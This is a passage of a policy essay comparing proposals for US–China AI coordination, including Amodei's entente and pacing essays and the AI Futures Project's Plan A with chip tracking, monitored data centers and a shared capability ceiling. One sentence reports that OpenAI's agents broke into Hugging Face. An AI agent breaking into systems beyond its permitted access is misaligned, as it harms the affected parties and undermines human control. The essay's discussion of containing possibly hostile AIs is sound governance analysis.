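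Amodei described the coalition in more detail in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing American Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other, a commitment missing from Aschenbrenner's benefit-sharing offer. They would have to accept limits at home, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against their own citizens.

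Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join. But members would have to reject the use of AI for repression, so China could not join without giving up much of its surveillance state. The magazine Current Affairs had already called his view of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". It objected partly because he would be strengthening an American government it considered dangerous, and Beijing would presumably share that objection.

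His next essay, published on 12 September, asked for something different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
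2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with proper attention to verification.

Amodei writes that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order". He also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", in a passage quoted by KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In 2024 he wanted China to give up competing before it received the coalition's benefits, but he now wants governments to seek its cooperation while it is still competing.

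Amodei still wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. To that end he would withhold advanced chips from China, act against smugglers and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. But he believes that companies could slow down together without sacrificing the lead, and he no longer thinks serious coordination must wait until China knows it has lost.

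Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, but he needs China's cooperation to get it. He puts the American lead at only about seven or eight months, so democracies that took the extra time by themselves could fall behind, even if Chinese companies slowed down somewhat too. According to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

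Chinese officials and state media objected to the combination of cooperation and chip controls. The Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labeled it a "grave danger". But the two governments announced their incident channel two weeks after the essay appeared, with the chip controls still in place. Beijing will evidently discuss accidents with a country that is trying to hold it back, though it may be much less willing to accept limits on its own progress.

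Outside evaluators would not solve this problem either. Evaluators inside American companies could convince Washington that the companies were keeping their word, but Beijing would want inspectors it had helped choose.

### Plan A: the deal comes first

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed alternative on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan is written as a story about the years to 2040, but AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the year Aschenbrenner also expects it.

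Like Aschenbrenner, Plan A assumes that a secret project could gain a decisive advantage and that each country will cheat if it can. But it rejects his conclusion that an early treaty would therefore be unstable, and tries to design one that would hold even if the two parties distrust each other.

In Plan A, an American president makes the offer in 2028 or 2029, after several alarms like the one over Mythos. China agrees because it shares the fear of losing control, and because it is behind and prefers an enforced tie to a likely defeat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the two countries would carry out the deal.

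The two governments would begin by tracking AI chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries could follow every new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments would move these chips to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each side could monitor what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

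Companies would keep building and selling AI, but under a ceiling on its abilities that both governments raised together. The governments would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant human experts. The plan relies on keeping AIs of that level contained in secure data centers, even if some are hostile. Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on making a superintelligence safe.

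Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described two further rules in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Laboratories would publish nearly everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. The countries would also make their progress reversible, because by the time a deal collapsed, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, and a new race would be even faster than the one it had prevented. Each side would hold a switch that could destroy the other's new data centers. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a war.

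Unlike Aschenbrenner's offer, Plan A would thus let both countries keep the power to punish a broken promise for as long as the agreement lasted. A government that broke the agreement would also lose most of the computing power it had gained under it, which would make cheating less attractive.

#### Hidden chips

The plan has to work despite the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden chips for a secret military project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

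Whether that is right depends on how many chips are missing and who has them. If China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, as the AI Futures Project assumed in *AI 2027*, a secret project with 1.5 percent of that would have about 0.2 percent of the world's total, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek has. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that tracing would miss more chips than that, about 5 percent of the world's total. If one government held a large part of these, its secret project could be bigger than DeepSeek, which is not far behind the American companies today. Plan A's openness would also help such a project, because its researchers could read the best training methods as soon as the laboratories published them.

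The schedule also leaves little room for error. A decade after a 2029 deal is 2039, one year before the plan's date for superintelligence. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved the safety problem. The secret project would continue too, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would make it easier to hide. The plan's defenders can reply that by the late 2030s both governments would have enormous numbers of expert AIs to help find a hidden data center or defend against whatever it produced.

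#### Would Washington sign?

Getting the United States to agree may be a harder problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Plan A would give Chinese companies American algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal instead protected a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as an attempt to contain China.

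Friedman's objection fits Trump's reluctance to share technology while the United States is ahead, and Plan A would give away the secret algorithms that a two-year lead would partly depend on. A compromise may be possible, such as a shared ceiling on AI abilities that leaves the United States with more chips. But to accept one, the American government would have to value avoiding a disastrous race more than its chance of winning, and in 2026 it did not.

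The AI Futures Project's story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, and the project puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten defends the plan as something to have ready when a crisis makes governments look for one. The alarm over Mythos did lead Washington and Beijing to hold talks, but the talks produced far less than a slowdown.

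#### Would it last?

Astral Codex Ten also raises the concern that the agreement would not last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. AI would put new strains on an agreement. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow more than ninefold in ten years, and the United States could overwhelm China without breaking any rule about chips. Plan A therefore also limits economic growth to one doubling a year and confines the fastest growth to zones that both countries monitor, which would extend disputes over inspections from data centers to factories.

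Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the first steps and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. His reason is that Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. This is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's sequence, since the United States would begin by giving up some of its speed. Hughes did something similar in 1921 when he offered to scrap American battleships. If China did not follow, the American lead would shrink, although Washington could speed up again while it was still ahead.

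### The proposals compared

The table sets these proposals beside Aschenbrenner's on the same four points.

| Proposal | When China gets an offer | What each side gives | What enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first, deal later (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Once an American victory is clear | Noninterference and peaceful benefits, for nonproliferation and safety norms | American military superiority | China attacks earlier or does not believe the promise |
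| Entente (Amodei, 2024) | After the coalition has won over most other countries | Benefits of AI, for support and an end to competition | Military superiority and control of chips | China forms its own bloc, or the coalition loses control of its AI |
| National bans (Tegmark, 2024) | No offer needed at first | Each gives up AI that nobody can control | Each government's fear for itself | One government decides that it can control superintelligence |
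| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe, 2024) | As soon as the coalition forms | Chips and benefits, for safety regulation | Denial of chips and cloud computing | China makes enough chips of its own |
| Contain and verify (Adler, 2025) | Before or after the race | Limits on the most dangerous abilities | Verification methods that still need research | A secret project goes unnoticed |
| Compete and bargain (Brundage and Werner, 2025) | Now | Reassurance and shared guardrails | Tracking of computing power | The race outruns the agreements |
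| Pacing (Amodei, 2026) | While democracies keep their lead | Slower progress on both sides | Outside evaluators at home; unsettled for China | China sees the offer as containment |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project, 2026) | In 2028 or 2029, before superintelligence | Open research and a shared ceiling on abilities | Monitored data centers that the rival can destroy | Washington refuses, or a hidden project breaks out |
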